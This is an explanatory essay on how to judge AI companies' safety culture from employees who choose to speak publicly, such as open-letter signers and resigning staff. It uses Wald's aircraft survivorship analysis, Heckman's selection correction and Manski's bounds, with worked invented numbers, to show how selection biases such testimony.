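# Judging an organization from the employees who choose to speak about it

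## Who speaks, who stays silent and what is being judged

Outsiders learn much of what they know about a company from people who have worked there. Employees resign in public, sign open letters, testify to legislatures and talk to reporters. Those who speak are a self-selected sample, not a random one, and their opinion of the company may be the reason they spoke. The problem is old, and it is pressing for the few firms that build the most capable AI systems because so much of their work happens out of public view.

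One example is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 4, 2024, signed by thirteen people. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to share this knowledge, and use confidentiality agreements to stop employees from sharing it.

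The signers asked the companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish critics through their financial stake in the firm. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization, and a culture of open criticism that still protected trade secrets. Their last request, which caused the most argument, was that companies not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed. In a response published by TIME, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

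Some readers were disappointed by how little the signers disclosed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the New York Times article that accompanied the letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher and an organizer of the group, said that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. An essay from CASMI, a center at Northwestern University, called it baffling that the signers had focused on a piece of paper instead of real dangers. Platformer did point out that the agreements the signers complained about also barred them from saying more.

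The small share of OpenAI employees who signed doesn't show how many others shared their worries. The company had more than 1,700 employees three months later, according to The Star's *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024), and four of the signers still worked there, or about one employee in 400. If 170 of the 1,700 shared the signers' worries, about one worried employee in 43 signed; if 1,020 did, about one in 255 signed. Both cases produce the same four signatures, so an outsider can't tell them apart without knowing how readily worried people sign letters.

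Signing does not always mean that someone is criticizing their own employer. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects statements from people on several sides, including Neel Nanda, the current Google DeepMind employee among the signatories. Nanda explained that he had nothing to warn about at his present or former employers and no specific criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He signed because he thought any company building such consequential technology should have to protect people who speak up.

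### Four groups of employees

Everyone who has worked at a company falls into one of four groups, depending on whether they still work there and whether they have said anything about it that reached the public.

| | Has spoken publicly | Has not spoken publicly |
|---|---|---|
| **Works there now** | The four anonymous OpenAI signers; Nanda at Google DeepMind | Nearly all of the current workforce |
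| **Has left** | Kokotajlo and the other former OpenAI signers | All other leavers, whose number outsiders seldom know |

A speaker, in this sense, may be anonymous and may be friendly to the employer. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, publicly told the signers that they were making a serious mistake. He thought their last request would let safety staff disclose confidential material on their own judgment, and he said that people at the leading labs had always been free to worry about AI risk in public. Achiam belongs in the same cell of the table as the four anonymous colleagues he disagreed with. Everyone else counts as silent staff, whatever they think.

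People also move between cells. Jacob Coxon is listed as an Anthropic employee among the signatories of another open letter, from July 2026. By September he had resigned, and Fortune (2026) quoted him urging researchers at the labs to consider calling for different conditions. Daniel Ziegler signed in 2024 as a former OpenAI employee and in 2026 as a current employee of Anthropic, a competitor, so his cell depends on which company is being judged. One person can also speak many times. William Saunders signed the 2024 letter and three months later told a Senate committee that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions by themselves (Saunders, 2024). He attached the letter to his testimony as an appendix. Counting statements instead of people would count him twice.

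### Three filters

Before testimony reaches a reader it has passed through three filters, each of which can change the mix of opinion.

People first decide whether to stay. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. After departures like these, a survey of current employees would find fewer worried people even if nobody had changed their mind, and a reporter who rang former employees would find more. (The estimate is itself a speaker's.)

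Current and former employees then decide whether to speak. In a comment reproduced by thezvi, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later worked at the AI evaluation organization METR, wrote that many researchers feel unable to criticize the labs frankly outside a small circle. She attributed this to confidentiality agreements, the informal ways a lab can make life harder for critics or their colleagues, and a wish to remain neutral experts. The 2024 signatures fit her account. Five of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed used their names, and none of the four current employees did.

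The wording of a letter and the attitude of management also affect who signs. The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signers. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers on the day of its release. That copy has 1,134 signers, of whom 267 (24 percent) were anonymous, compared with 46 percent in 2024. Achiam, who had opposed the earlier letter, signed this one. It would be rash to infer that concern had grown a hundredfold in two years, because signing had become much less risky and the request was different.

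The press is the last filter. Reporters can quote only the people they can find, and they have reason to prefer people with something alarming to say. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) attributes a fear to "many employees" based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and both factors may have affected who those sources were. The same person can also be a source for several articles. Kokotajlo supplied the Bing complaint in the New York Times, the account of a resignation in VentureBeat and the estimate of departures in Goldman's article.

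In an invented company of 100 employees, 20 think its safety testing is poor, so the prevalence of that view, its share of the whole workforce, is 20 percent. Five of the 20 worried employees talk to a newspaper, and so does one of the 80 contented ones. A reader hears from six people, five of them worried, and may conclude that nearly everyone at the company is worried. The gap between five in six and one in five is selection bias, the error that arises when a person's chance of being heard depends on what is being measured. The bias can also run the other way. If the worried employees fear for their jobs and the contented ones enjoy giving interviews, the newspaper will greatly understate how common the worry is.

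Selection limits what a reader can learn about the other 94 employees from the six who spoke, but it doesn't make those six wrong. The five worried employees may be right in every detail about the testing, and the one contented employee may work in a different building.

### Events, prevalence and safety culture

How much that limit matters depends on what the speaker is claiming. If the claim is that the company did a particular thing at a particular time, one well-placed witness with documents can be enough. An example from 2024 is the dispute over the papers that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. Kokotajlo said that refusing to promise not to criticize the company would have cost him his vested equity, the part of his stake he had already earned. Vox had published leaked documents on the practice, as VentureBeat noted, and OpenAI said that it would not enforce the terms. Kokotajlo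 was self-selected, but that hardly mattered because there were documents. They would still have been good evidence even if a poll had shown that most of the staff had never heard of the clause.

The usual measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an engineer says that a company skipped a required safety test and produces an internal email admitting it. The chance of such an email surfacing might be 20 percent if the company skipped the test and 1 percent if it did not, allowing for forgery or misunderstanding, which gives a ratio of 20. A reader who began with odds of one to four that the test was skipped (a 20 percent chance) should now hold odds of 20 to four, or about 83 percent. A rumor with a ratio of two would raise the same reader's estimate to only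 33 percent. Evidence with a ratio of one changes nothing, and the four current OpenAI signatures come close to that on the question of whether most of the staff were worried, because a company of that size could easily have four willing signers either way.

That question is about prevalence, so answering it requires a denominator, the number of people who could have held the view or had the experience. The claim about "many employees" doesn't give one, and neither does the opposite claim. Platformer wrote that most OpenAI employees seemed content. It pointed out that jobs there were much sought after and that the vast majority of the staff had threatened to quit in November 2023 unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, refused to sign that threat and said that colleagues were under pressure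 to do so. If he is right, even signatures from nearly all the staff are a poor guide to what people privately thought.

For the 2026 letter, the share of employees who signed can at least be estimated. Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for each company, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi) reprinted the results: 546 of 5,567 at Anthropic (9.8 percent), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 of 10,219 at Google and its DeepMind unit (1.9 percent). The Google figure is uncertain because *Google DeepMind* (Woo, 2025) put DeepMind alone at 5,600 employees in September 2025, which would raise the share to 3.6 percent. But the signers gave their employer as Google, and at least one worked in its cloud business, so DeepMind's headcount doesn't match the group that signed. Even an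 exact share would not measure how many employees agree with the letter, since some who would agree may never see it and others may sign because their chief executive did.

Judging an organization's safety culture requires still more evidence. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 and said that "safety culture and processes" had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1998), one of its advisory groups introduced the term in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* gives the current definition, which is the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that ensure safety issues receive "as an overriding priority" the attention their significance warrants.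 Put simply, safety culture is the shared practices and priorities that determine how an organization treats hazards when safety competes with other goals.

Each part of the IAEA's definition needs its own evidence. For attitudes in individuals, the evidence has to show how common they are, and because the agency expects commitment at all levels, the views of one team are not enough. Characteristics of an organization show up in events, such as which tests it ran, what it did with the results, and how it treated the person who objected. Showing that safety is an overriding priority also takes a record of what the organization did when safety conflicted with a launch date, because anyone can put safety first when doing so requires no sacrifice. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the advisory group's guidance on judging safety culture, has a chapter headed "Tangible evidence".

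By this standard, CASMI's complaint about the 2024 letter overlooks relevant evidence. The IAEA lists open communication about safety and a questioning attitude among the things an employer must encourage, so a contract that makes criticism expensive is itself evidence about safety culture. The signers were well placed to provide that evidence.

The good character of employees does not settle how to judge their organization either. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and argued that AI companies should plan as slowly and carefully as nuclear plants do. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported that Robinson described former colleagues as smart, hard-working and well-meaning, but held that the company was failing to take the care it needed to as it rushed from one launch to the next.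 If Robinson is right, a survey could find conscientious staff in every department of a company with a weak safety culture. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had failed the company's own safety tests. This is evidence of the company's conduct and counts in its favor, but it is only one decision, and the public may never hear about launches that should have been cancelled. A fair judgment would also need to consider the company's other launches that year, including what the tests found and who argued for delay.

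## How leaving and speaking distort the sample

Evidence that goes missing for a reason is an old problem in statistics, and the best-known example comes from the Second World War. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, wanted to estimate how likely a warplane was to survive a hit, but the military could count holes only in the planes that had come back.

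### Wald's missing planes

*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a set of memoranda written around 1943, works through an example in which 380 of 400 planes returned. Of these, 320 had no hits, 32 had one, 20 had two, 4 had three, 2 had four and 2 had five. Someone who looked only at the returned planes might conclude that hits were harmless, since the 60 damaged planes had survived all 102 of their hits.

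Wald let *q* stand for the chance that a plane survives any single hit, and assumed to begin with that this chance is the same for the first hit as for the fifth. A plane then survives two hits with probability *q*², three with *q*³, and so on. To find *q*, Wald imagined the same mission flown against dummy bullets, which leave a mark but do no damage. All 400 planes would come home, each with its full number of hits. Real bullets let only a fraction *q* of the one-hit planes return, so the 32 planes that came back with one hit stand for 32/*q* planes. The 20 with two hits stand for 20/*q*². Added together, these groups have to make up the 80 planes that took at least one hit. In general, if *a*ᵢ is the share of all planes sent that returned with *i* hits,

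*a*₁/*q* + *a*₂/*q*² + … + *a*ₙ/*q*ⁿ = 1 − *a*₀

and in the example

0.08/*q* + 0.05/*q*² + 0.01/*q*³ + 0.005/*q*⁴ + 0.005/*q*⁵ = 0.20.

The only solution between zero and one is *q* = 0.851, so each hit had about a 15 percent chance of bringing the plane down. With that value, we can estimate how many of the 20 missing planes went down on the first hit, how many on the second, and so on.

| Hits with dummy bullets | Planes that returned | Estimated planes in the group | Estimated losses |
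|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 380 | 400 | 20 |

The calculation works because Wald knew how many planes had set out. If the military had sent 420 and the same 380 had come back in the same condition, the equation would give a *q* of about 0.76, and the estimated chance that a hit destroys the plane would rise from 15 to 24 percent.

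It also takes an assumption about the planes nobody could inspect. Wald assumed that enemy fire had brought them down, rather than, say, engine failure, as Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*. The assumption that every hit is equally dangerous matters even more, and it implies a 45 percent chance of surviving five hits. In later memoranda, Wald assumed only that each hit is at least as dangerous as the one before. Under that weaker assumption, the chance could be as low as 9 percent, because all 20 lost planes might have survived four hits and been brought down by the fifth. Anyone who doubts the stronger assumption can report bounds like this one instead of a single figure.

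Estimating which parts of a plane were most vulnerable was harder. Wald observed that if every hit on the returning planes is in one area, either the enemy never hits the other area or every hit there is fatal. Hits on returning planes can't show which is true, so he used outside information, such as how the guns' fire was known to spread or a test with dummy bullets. In one of his invented examples, the engines make up 27 percent of the plane's surface but have only 19 percent of the hits on returning planes. If hits fall evenly over the surface, planes hit in the engines must have been lost more often than others. Wald's method puts the chance of surviving an engine hit at 61 percent, compared with 95 percent for a hit on the fuselage.

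In the popular version of this story, officers want to put armor where the returning bombers have the most holes, and Wald tells them to put it where there are none. Casselman found no such advice in the memoranda, which are very technical, and at first thought there was little evidence for the best parts of the tale. A postscript partly revises this view. W. Allen Wallis, a colleague of Wald's, had recalled in print that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald had good evidence that hits in combat fell evenly over the plane. The familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots is much more recent. *That Survivorship Bias Plane* (Liu, 2025) traces it to the designer Cameron Moll, who around 2005 put made-up dots on the outline of a commercial aircraft for talks at web conferences. Analysts did apply Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam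 wars, according to the publisher of Wald (1980).

Outsiders who judge a company by its employees usually have less to go on than Wald did. They may know the headcount, which corresponds to his 400 planes, but they have no equivalent of the dummy-bullet test to measure how readily a worried employee talks. If nobody on a company's testing team has ever complained in public, the team may be content, or its members may have the most to lose by complaining.

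### Who leaves

Surveying only current employees introduces survivorship bias, the selection bias that comes from observing only those who stayed or survived. The same bias would affect a study of warplane damage that examined only the planes that returned. Former employees may still give interviews, however, so outsiders can also make the opposite mistake of listening only to people who left.

In an invented company with 1,000 staff, 300 are concerned about safety. Over a year, 30 percent of the concerned staff (90 people) and 10 percent of the others (70 people) leave, so 56 percent of the leavers are concerned. Of the 840 who stay, 210, or 25 percent, are concerned. Judging by former staff would therefore overstate the original 30 percent by 26 percentage points, and judging by current staff would understate it by five.

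These figures are easier to follow as odds. The odds that a random employee was concerned at the start were 300 to 700. Concerned staff were three times as likely to leave as the others, so the odds among leavers were three times as high, 900 to 700. They were only seven-ninths as likely to stay (70 percent against 90), so the odds among stayers fell to 1 to 3. If concerned and unconcerned staff had left at the same rate, 30 percent of both former and current staff would have been concerned, however many people left.

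In this example, former staff mislead more than current staff because there are fewer of them. The two errors cancel when each group is weighted by its size. The 16 percent of the workforce who left were 56 percent concerned and the 84 percent who stayed were 25 percent concerned, which averages to 30 percent. An outsider could recover the original figure from a fair survey of both groups and a count of the leavers, which companies seldom publish.

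Repeated surveys of current staff can also mislead. If the same leaving rates continue and nobody joins, the concerned share of the remaining staff falls from 25 percent after one year to 21 percent after two and 17 percent after three. A manager could mistake this for growing confidence in the company's safety work. New employees may slow the fall or speed it up. If the company replaces the first 160 leavers and only 16 of the replacements are concerned, the share after one year is 23 percent instead of 25. AI labs could plausibly hire this way, by favoring applicants with agreeable beliefs.

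The bias could also go the other way. Some worried employees stay because they think they can do more good inside, or because they would lose money by leaving. If 30 percent of the staff were concerned, and 10 percent of them left along with 20 percent of everyone else, concerned people would make up 18 percent of the leavers and 33 percent of the stayers. Kokotajlo's estimate of departures from OpenAI suggests that staff who worked on long-term risks, a group likely to be concerned, left at a high rate. To use that estimate to correct for the bias, an outsider would also need the leaving rate for everyone else over the same months and some idea of how many concerned people worked outside that group.

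In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organizations become more uniform over time through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organizations that seem to suit them, the organizations hire those who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. If Schneider is right, a company's staff are unrepresentative of their profession even before anyone resigns, and resignations make them more so.

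There is good evidence that organizations are fairly uniform. Schneider and colleagues (1998) compared personality test results for about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations and found that managers at the same organization resembled each other more than chance would explain. But uniformity at a single moment doesn't show that misfits left, because people may also grow more like their colleagues over time. Studies that track people for several years are more informative about whether misfits leave. Susan Jackson and colleagues (1991) followed the top management teams of 93 bank holding companies for four years and found higher turnover in the more mixed teams, although they measured differences in things like age, education and career history, not opinions.

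Evidence on individual departures gives the theory weaker support. A 2005 meta-analysis by Amy Kristof-Brown and colleagues found that employees' poor fit with their organization had a correlation of about 0.35 with intending to quit, but only about 0.14 with actually quitting. The invented company above assumes a stronger effect, with a correlation of 0.25 between being concerned and leaving. With a correlation of 0.14 and the same 160 departures, about 45 percent of the leavers and 27 percent of the stayers would be concerned. None of these figures comes from an AI company, and concern about safety may drive people out more strongly than ordinary poor fit does, especially when they think the stakes are high.

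People's views may also change after they leave, which the discussion above does not account for. A person may become critical after being dismissed, or may see the company differently after a few months at a competitor. Such people add to the number of concerned leavers even though they were never among the 300, and a survey of former staff would not distinguish them unless it asked when they formed their views.

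### Who speaks

The effect of speaking on the sample follows the same arithmetic as the effect of leaving. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of one thing once another is known, the concerned share of the speakers is

(prevalence × speaking rate of concerned staff) ÷ (speaking rate of all staff).

Suppose 14 of a company's 1,000 employees speak publicly about it, and 10 of them are critical. For simplicity, suppose also that concerned speakers always criticize the company and other speakers never do. Two quite different companies could produce this result.

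| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned staff | 200 | 500 |
| Their speaking rate | 5% | 2% |
| Critical speakers | 10 | 10 |
| Other staff | 800 | 500 |
| Their speaking rate | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Other speakers | 4 | 4 |

Concerned employees make up 20 percent of company A and 50 percent of company B, but in both companies 71 percent of the speakers are critical. An outsider who sees only the 14 statements cannot tell which company they came from. If each employee decides independently whether to speak, the likelihood ratio between the two companies is about 1.01, so the statements are almost no evidence either way.

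A larger sample would not help. With 10,000 employees and the same rates, each company would have 140 speakers, 100 of them critical, and the two companies would be just as hard to tell apart. Random error shrinks as a sample grows, but this ambiguity arises because the data contain only two numbers (the critical and the uncritical speakers) while the model has three unknowns (the prevalence and two speaking rates). Wald had the same problem with the hits that were all in one area.

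Any estimate of how many employees are concerned therefore depends on how likely concerned people are to speak compared with their colleagues. In company A they are ten times as likely to speak, and in company B two and a half times. Taking the 71 percent at face value assumes that both groups speak at the same rate. If fear makes concerned staff only half as likely to speak as their colleagues, the same 14 speakers imply that 83 percent of the workforce is concerned. Much of the disagreement about whether "many" or only a few employees of a lab are worried is about this ratio, though hardly anyone estimates it.

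If a trustworthy outside source established that 2 percent of concerned staff speak, the 10 critical speakers would imply 500 concerned people, which would identify the company as B. A change in how difficult or risky it is to speak can also help, if it affects concerned staff and others differently. Without such evidence, a reader's conclusion about the prevalence of concern mostly reflects the assumption they started with.

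The distortions from leaving and speaking can also compound. The next example uses the same leaving rates as before, with a workforce ten times larger to avoid fractions of people. It assumes that people who have left speak more readily than those who stayed, especially if they are concerned.

| Group | People | Speaking rate | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, concerned | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| Left, others | 700 | 2% | 14 |
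| Stayed, concerned | 2,100 | 1% | 21 |
| Stayed, others | 6,300 | 1% | 63 |

Of the 188 speakers, 111 (59 percent) are concerned, about twice the true prevalence of 30 percent. Leavers make up 16 percent of the workforce but 55 percent of the speakers. The share was even higher among the OpenAI signers of the 2024 letter, where seven of the eleven had left the company. A reporter whose contacts are mostly former employees would hear from a group that is 87 percent concerned, while one who interviewed current employees would find 25 percent.

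### Heckman's correction

Economists often face samples of this kind. For instance, they want to know how schooling affects wages, but see wages only for people who have jobs. In 1976 James Heckman proposed a way to correct for such selection, and researchers in other fields adopted it. *Is the Magic Still There?* (Bushway, Johnson and Slocum, 2007) reviews its use in criminology, where researchers see the length of a prison sentence only for offenders sent to prison.

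Selection can distort both averages and comparisons between groups. In an example with 54 criminal cases, Bushway and colleagues raised every sentence below a cutoff to the cutoff, which weakened the apparent link between the seriousness of a crime and the length of the sentence. Similarly, if employees speak only once their concern passes a certain level, speakers from a calm team and an alarmed team may sound about equally worried, leading a listener to underrate the difference between the teams.

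Heckman's method has two steps. The first uses data on everyone, speakers and silent staff alike, to estimate how likely each person is to speak, given known characteristics such as seniority and department. The estimate comes from a probit model, which assumes that whatever else moves a person to speak (temperament, anger, a persuasive friend) follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For each speaker the analyst then calculates the inverse Mills ratio,

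*λ* = *φ*(*c*) / *Φ*(*c*),

where *Φ*(*c*) is the probability that someone with those characteristics speaks and *φ*(*c*) is the height of the bell curve at the same point. The ratio measures how strong the unobserved push must have been, on average, among people like this who did speak. For people with a 90 percent chance of speaking it is about 0.2 standard deviations, as nearly all of them speak anyway. For people with a 1.4 percent chance, the overall rate at companies A and B, it is about 2.55.

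The second step is an ordinary regression of the speakers' opinions on their characteristics, with *λ* added as one more variable:

expected opinion of a speaker = *Xβ* + *ρσλ*.

Here *Xβ* is the expected opinion of everyone with those characteristics, whether or not they speak, *σ* is the spread of opinions around that value, and *ρ* is the correlation between unobserved influences on whether someone speaks and unobserved influences on their opinion. If the speakers with the largest *λ* are also the most critical, the regression attributes part of their criticism to selection and removes it. If *ρ* is zero, no correction is needed.

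For the correction to be believable, the analyst needs something that affects whether people speak but not what they think. Econometricians call this an exclusion restriction. In HIV surveys, for example, many people refuse the test, and they may differ from those who accept. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* uses the identity of the interviewer. Some interviewers persuade more people to take the test than others, but which interviewer a household gets depends on the survey's design and shouldn't depend on anyone's health.

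Suppose, with invented numbers, that one interviewer persuades 60 of 100 people to take the test, and 27 percent of those tested are infected. Another persuades 90 of 100, and 32 percent are infected. If the two groups of 100 are alike, the second interviewer's extra 30 tests found between 12 and 13 more cases, an infection rate of 42 percent. Reluctant people are evidently infected more often, and the 10 whom nobody persuaded may be too. That last inference goes beyond the data and relies on the bell curve.

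The choice of curve can change the estimate a good deal. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* analyzed a survey in which some respondents received a food voucher, and used the voucher as the variable that affects participation. Of the women who took the HIV test, 27 percent were positive. Filling in results for the refusers from their age, education, household possessions and similar information raised the estimate only to 28 percent. A selection model based on the normal distribution gave 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 23 to 42. A model that used the same data but a different formula for how willingness to take the test and infection vary together gave 39 percent, with an interval from 31 to 47.

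It is hard to think of an equivalent of the voucher for employees, something that affects who speaks but is unconnected to their opinions. A non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a person promises not to criticize a company, affects who speaks, but people who refuse to sign one are likely to be more critical to begin with, as Kokotajlo's case suggests. Savings make it easier to risk a job, but at a company that pays in shares they also depend on how long a person has stayed. Being contacted by a reporter would come closer if the reporter picked names at random, but reporters seldom have reason to do that.

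Researchers with much better data have also struggled with this method. Bushway and colleagues examined 25 articles that used some form of it in the journal *Criminology* over two decades, and found only four with potentially valid exclusion restrictions. Many articles also had calculation errors, such as using the wrong model in the first step or miscalculating the inverse Mills ratio. The method still produces an answer without an exclusion restriction, but *λ* then depends on the same characteristics that already appear in the second step, and over much of its range it is close to a straight-line function of them. As a result, the regression can barely separate the effect of selection from the effect of a characteristic such as seniority, and the margins of error can become very large. Puhani's *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (2000) surveyed simulation studies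 of the method and strongly recommended checking for this problem before choosing an estimator.

A handful of public statements about an employer doesn't provide the data the method needs at almost any stage. The first step requires the characteristics of the employees who kept quiet, and outsiders might be able to collect job titles and starting dates from LinkedIn but little more. The standard second step requires opinions on a continuous scale, but most readers can only sort speakers into critical and not critical. Bushway and colleagues list using the method on such yes-or-no outcomes among its common misapplications. At companies A and B, the second step would also have just 14 people in it.

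The low speaking rate also means the model has to extrapolate further. In the HIV example most people took the test, so the model had to estimate results only for a minority. At a company where 1.4 percent of the staff speak, it has to estimate the views of the other 98.6 percent from the extreme end of the curve. With a *λ* of 2.55, the average speaker is more critical than the average employee by about a quarter of a standard deviation if the correlation *ρ* is 0.1, and by nearly 1.3 if it is 0.5. Fourteen statements can't show which correlation is right. Even if the correlation were known, the shape of the curve would still be uncertain. Replacing the bell curve with the Laplace distribution, which has the same spread but more extreme cases, raises the average push among speakers from 2.55 to about 3.2 standard deviations.

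## What the number of speakers can prove about the whole workforce

Heckman's method uses an assumed curve to fill in the missing opinions. In the late 1980s Charles Manski, an economist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, suggested leaving them blank at first and working out how low and how high the true figure could be. These bounds don't depend on any theory of why some people kept quiet.

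### Worst-case bounds

The bounds follow from the law of total probability. For a workforce, this law means that the prevalence of a view is the average of its prevalence among speakers and among silent staff, weighted by the size of each group:

prevalence = *c*₁*s* + *c*₀(1 − *s*).

Here *s* is the share of staff who have spoken, *c*₁ is the share of speakers who are concerned, and *c*₀ is the share of silent staff who are concerned. With a headcount and a list of speakers, an outsider can work out *s* and *c*₁. They can't learn *c*₀ from the speakers' statements, but it must lie between 0 and 1 because it is a share. The share of all staff who are concerned is therefore at least *c*₁*s*, if none of the silent staff are concerned, and at most *c*₁*s* + (1 − *s*), if all of them are.

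Suppose 13 of a company's 1,000 employees speak publicly. Twelve are critical and one is content. The share of all employees who are concerned could be anywhere from 1.2 percent (12 in 1,000), if none of the other 987 is concerned, to 99.9 percent (999 in 1,000), if all of them are.

A survey can give much tighter bounds because more people answer it. If 600 of the 1,000 employees respond and 180 of them (30 percent) are concerned, the prevalence is at least 18 percent and at most 58 percent. An outsider can then rule out that only a handful of people are concerned, and also that three-quarters of the staff are. The bounds are 40 points apart because 40 percent of the staff did not answer. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988) points out that this width depends only on the share of answers that are missing, not on what the respondents said.

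Manski illustrated the bounds with a study of homelessness. Researchers interviewed a random sample of homeless people in Minneapolis in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later to see who had found a home. They located 64 of the 106 men, and 21 of those had a home, so the share for all 106 lay between 20 and 59 percent. They located only 14 of the 31 women, and 3 of those had a home, so the share for all 31 lay between 10 and 65 percent. Among the people the researchers found, the men had done better (33 percent against 21), but the missing people could easily reverse that. When two groups both have missing answers, the range of possible differences between them is as wide as their two ranges added together, here 94 percentage points. The same problem arises when comparing two companies by the employees who speak about them.

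Larger samples don't narrow the bounds unless a larger share of people respond. In *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, Horowitz and Manski (1995) used a random sample of 6,812 Americans to estimate what share of their generation had a job in 1991. Employment status was available for 5,556 of them, and 78 percent of those were employed, so the bounds were 63.6 and 82.1 percent. Sampling error added only a little over one percentage point of uncertainty to each bound, while the bounds themselves were 18 points apart. Horowitz and Manski noted that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey had used the same bound as early as 1954 to examine how refusals affected the Kinsey report on sexual behavior, although Manski had presented it as new in 1988.

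Even the lower bound assumes that the 12 critics mean what they say and are talking about the same thing. If five of them object to skipped safety tests, four to their pay and three to the launch schedule, the lower bound for concern about testing is 0.5 percent rather than 1.2. False answers widen the range in both directions. If as many as 30 of the 600 survey answers could be false, the bounds of 18 and 58 percent become 15 and 61.

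### Adding assumptions one at a time

A range of 18 to 58 percent may be too wide to be useful, and without more answers, the only way to narrow it is to assume something about the people who didn't respond. Starting from the widest range lets a reader see how much of the final answer comes from the data and how much from each assumption.

| Assumption about the 400 non-respondents | Prevalence | What could justify it |
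|---|---|---|
| None | 18–58% | – |
| At least 60 of them are concerned | 24–58% | 60 of them signed an internal petition on the subject |
| They are no more concerned than respondents | 18–30% | Concerned staff were eager to answer and trusted the survey to be anonymous |
| They are at least as concerned as respondents | 30–58% | Staff feared that managers could trace critical answers |
| Their concerned share is within 10 points of the respondents' | 26–34% | Earlier surveys at the company found small differences |
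| They are exactly as concerned as respondents | 30% | A computer fault deleted 400 answers at random |

Assuming that non-respondents are no more concerned than respondents cuts the 40-point range by 28 points. It amounts to assuming that concerned staff were at least as likely to respond as their colleagues. The opposite assumption is just as easy to defend, and the 600 answers can't be used to tell which is right because they contain no information about the other 400 people. Horowitz and Manski therefore call such assumptions untestable. Evidence for them has to come from elsewhere, such as how the company ran the survey or the results of a follow-up with people who had not replied. Horowitz and Manski also saw a use for the widest range, because researchers who disagree about the assumptions can at least agree that the truth lies inside it.

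For the 13 speakers, the same assumption is of little use. If silent staff are no more concerned than speakers, prevalence could still be anywhere from 1.2 to 92 percent. An assumption about the speaking rate narrows the range more. If between 2 and 10 percent of concerned employees speak publicly, the 12 critics imply 120 to 600 concerned employees, or 12 to 60 percent of the workforce. As the example of companies A and B showed, an outsider can't work out that rate from the statements themselves. One possible source is a similar company where an internal survey had leaked, so that the number of concerned employees could be compared with the number who had spoken.

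### How different the others would have to be

Often the reader only wants to know whether a conclusion would still hold if the non-respondents differed from the respondents, and doesn't need an exact figure. Sensitivity analysis tests this by finding how much the two groups would have to differ to overturn the conclusion.

In the survey, each additional 10 percent of non-respondents who are concerned raises the overall prevalence by four points. The last two columns below show each possibility as response rates, which are easier to judge.

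| Non-respondents who are concerned | Prevalence | Response rate of concerned staff | Response rate of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 100% | 51% |
| 17.5% | 25% | 72% | 56% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 38% | 47% | 68% |
| 80% | 50% | 36% | 84% |
| 100% | 58% | 31% | 100% |

Suppose a newspaper concludes from the survey that concerned employees are a minority. That would be wrong only if more than 80 percent of non-respondents were concerned, compared with 30 percent of respondents, which would mean that concerned staff were less than half as likely to answer as everyone else. This is hard to believe if an outside firm ran the survey and kept the answers anonymous, but much easier to believe if the answers went to the head of each department. The claim that at least a quarter of the staff are concerned is less secure, since it fails if fewer than 17.5 percent of non-respondents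 are concerned.

Counting the 13 speakers, most of the workforce is concerned if at least 49.4 percent of the silent staff are. If nobody had spoken, the threshold would have been 50 percent. A claim by either side about what most employees think therefore depends almost entirely on the views of people who have said nothing.

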